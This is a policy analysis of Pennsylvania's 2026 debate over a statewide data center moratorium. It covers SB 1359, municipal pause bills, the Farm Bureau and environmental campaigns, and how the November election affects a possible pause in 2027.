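The only known vote on the text of SB 1359 came about a week after supporters rallied for the bill in June. Sen. Rosemary Brown tried to substitute that text for a weaker bill in the Senate Local Government Committee. The committee rejected her amendment nine to two, according to Brown's *Senate Committee Votes on Brown’s Statewide Data Center Moratorium Amendment*. Brown presumably cast one of the two votes in favor, so at most one Democrat on the committee supported it. Some who voted no may have wanted to keep the weaker bill, so the vote probably understates support for a pause somewhat.

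### Is this the pause the Farm Bureau wants?

The bureau has not publicly endorsed SB 1359. It says it wants a pause to allow for study, but the bill doesn't require any. The bureau also calls its own proposed pause "limited", which doesn't fit well with the bill's 1-megawatt threshold and ban on approving projects already filed. The bill's 36-month pause is temporary, but it is four months longer than the Lake Tahoe moratorium that the US Supreme Court upheld.

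The bureau hasn't made the threshold or length of its proposed pause clear in public, so the two pauses could still turn out to be similar. The bill's treatment of power lines would suit the bureau's members near Allenwood, but its treatment of pending applications might trouble members who have agreed to sell land to a developer still waiting for permits.

### Pauses for townships that want them

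The committee preferred to let municipalities decide. It voted 10 to 1 to approve Republican senator Jarrett Coleman's Senate Bill 1345, which would let a municipality stop accepting and considering new applications for hyperscale data centers for up to 18 months while it revised its ordinances. Another Senate committee approved the bill 13 to 4 on 11 July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pennsylvania Senate Advances Bill Allowing 18-Month Data Center Moratoriums* (2026).

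The Local Government Committee also approved House Bill 2496, sponsored by Democratic representative Paul Friel, which would allow a 180-day pause without a declaration that local zoning is invalid. A reporter told The Allegheny Front that the pause would apply retroactively from the day officials advertised that they were considering it, so a developer couldn't avoid it by filing after that day.

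In *PA Senate Committee to Hear Weak Data Center Bill*, Food & Water Watch called Friel's bill an "insulting farce" because townships with zoning can already gain six months. The group overlooks the value of making the bill retroactive, but six months is a short time for a part-time township board to write an ordinance, so Coleman's 18 months would be more useful. Neither bill would help a township much if its neighbor welcomed the data center and the power line still crossed both townships.

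### Two legislators named Brown

Two Republican legislators named Brown have separate data center proposals, and only one wants a statewide pause. Representative Marla Brown, from Lawrence County in western Pennsylvania, made the farmland sales proposal. Senator Rosemary Brown, who represents the area around Scranton and the Poconos, co-sponsored SB 1359 and has her own "Residents First" package.

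Marla Brown's proposal was not yet a bill when Walters reported on it. The article says it would prohibit building data centers on farmland, although the headline described it as blocking farmers from selling to data centers. Under a building ban, a farmer could still legally sell to a data center developer, but few developers would pay data center prices for land where they couldn't build one, so the owner might lose nearly as much as under a sales ban.

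A permanent ban could cost an owner with an offer like Mervin Raudabaugh's about $52,000 an acre. Pennsylvania's preservation program pays farmers who give up all their development rights, while a ban would take away one valuable use without payment. However, zoning routinely does the same, and Marla Brown argues that the state has to protect its food supply for future generations.

Her proposal matches the bureau's older position against building on prime farmland more closely than SB 1359 does. It would leave former industrial sites open to data centers and wouldn't expire. It would do more than the bureau asked for in May if it covered all farmland, including poor land that barely breaks even.

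Rosemary Brown announced the Residents First package and her support for a moratorium on 24 February, according to Tiffany P (2026), in *Brown Announces “Residents First” Legislative Package Addressing Data Center Development*. The package would strengthen local review, require independent impact studies and make developers' plans more public. The studies would supply some of the evidence that SB 1359 doesn't require. Her district includes Archbald, where developers have proposed six campuses with 51 buildings, which probably helps explain why she went further than most of her party.

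### The campaign for a pause

Environmental groups began campaigning for a pause months before the Farm Bureau did. PennFuture called for one on 18 March and set out four policies for the state to adopt before lifting it. These would protect air and water, stop other customers from subsidizing data centers, make developers secure power before connecting to the grid, and promote new clean energy. None of the four deals specifically with farmland or eminent domain.

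Food & Water Watch wants to go further and called for a nationwide moratorium in October 2025. It endorsed Muth's bill when she filed it at the end of May, according to its *PA Sen. Muth Introduces Comprehensive Bipartisan Data Center Moratorium* (2026). On 23 June, the group bused more than 180 residents to Harrisburg, and supporters filled the Capitol Rotunda. None of the speakers said anything positive about Shapiro, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Residents call for Pa. data center moratorium* (2026).

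The campaign's leaders don't always sound as if they want a temporary pause. Megan McDonough, the group's state director, described the rally's message as "no data centers in Pennsylvania" in WPXI's *Western Pennsylvanians head to Harrisburg to support data center moratorium legislation* (2026). Marcille-Kerslake wrote that the state should use the time to decide "if — not how" data centers can coexist with residents. This may be awkward for the Farm Bureau, which describes its own pause as temporary and limited, particularly since opponents already point to fracking pauses that became bans.

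The bureau and the environmental groups still need each other to get a pause. Environmental groups can fill the Rotunda with supporters but have less influence with rural Republicans, who are more used to hearing from farmers.

### The November election

Democrats won the state Senate on 3 November for the first time in more than three decades. They flipped four Republican seats and lost one of their own, turning a 27–23 Republican majority into a 26–24 Democratic one, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Shapiro gains powerful trifecta as Democrats win both House and Senate* (2026). They also kept the House. Unofficial results gave them at least 111 of its 203 seats, with four races still uncalled the next day. Shapiro beat Garrity in a landslide.

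Data centers were an issue in at least 20 competitive legislative races, according to Spotlight PA's *Data center politics take over PA midterms* (2026). Candidates in both parties faced attacks for being too close to the industry. In Montgomery County, one ad accused Democrat Chris Thomas of taking money from "data center insiders", which he denied, and a progressive-aligned group attacked Republican senator Tracy Pennycuick for backing faster permits. In the 40th District, neither Rosemary Brown nor her Democratic opponent, Brian Wrightson, was pro-industry, and Wrightson made opposing data centers the main focus of his campaign.

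Rizzo (2026) reported in *Data Center Outrage Swept Pennsylvania Democrats Into Office. What Comes Next?* that Democrats who flipped seats planned to prioritize regulating data centers in 2027. Anger at data centers probably helped some of them win, but its effect is hard to separate from other factors in a midterm election, when the president's party usually loses seats.

The result is weaker evidence of demand for a pause. Garrity, who wanted a total pause, lost the governor's race badly to Shapiro, who had declined to order one. Many voters who disliked data centers may have preferred Shapiro for other reasons or thought his August order was enough.

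### Could a pause pass in 2027?

The two-year legislative session ended on 30 November, and bills that hadn't become law expired. SB 1359 never got a floor vote, so its supporters have to reintroduce it. Marla Brown also has to reintroduce her proposal if she still wants to pursue it. The GRID and municipal pause bills don't appear to have passed either, so they would need to be reintroduced too.

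With their new majority, Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach the Senate floor, which removes one obstacle to a pause. But a bill needs 26 votes to pass the Senate, and there are exactly 26 Democrats, so supporters would need a Republican vote for each Democrat who opposed a pause. Some Democrats may be reluctant to support one because building trades unions want the construction work, and New York's plumbers and pipefitters fought that state's pause.

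Shapiro could also veto a statewide pause. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 34 senators and 136 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, supporters would need eight Republican senators and about two dozen Republican representatives. Before the election, Seal (2026) reported in *With a Trifecta, Pennsylvania Democrats Would Pass Energy Reforms* that Shapiro might be "the limiting factor" on environmental legislation even if his party won the Senate.

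Between the election and early December, no Democratic leader appears to have promised a pause. Their stated priorities include a higher minimum wage, abortion rights and money for mass transit. Senate Democratic leader Jay Costa praised Shapiro's August order as "commonsense leadership" in the Governor's Office's *What People Are Saying About Governor Shapiro's Executive Order* (2026). That suggests Costa would start from GRID instead of Muth's bill.

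McDevitt (2026) writes in *What Democratic control in Harrisburg could mean for Pennsylvania data centers* that Democrats will also have to weigh public objections to data centers against the state's need for revenue. This could make repealing the tax exemption more attractive than a pause. The state projects that the exemption will cost $188 million in the current fiscal year, $260 million in the next and $517 million by 2030–31, according to figures published by the Kleinman Center. Repeal would bring in some of that money for transit or other priorities, but not all of it if developers went elsewhere.

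The most likely results in 2027 are therefore a law based on GRID and some kind of optional pause for municipalities, which already has support in both parties. A short statewide pause is less likely but possible. Shapiro changed his position considerably in the six months before August, and he may change it again if opposition keeps growing, especially as he is rumored to be considering a run for president in 2028. The Farm Bureau can also now ask legislators to sponsor a pause on its own terms, without taking a position on Muth's old bill.
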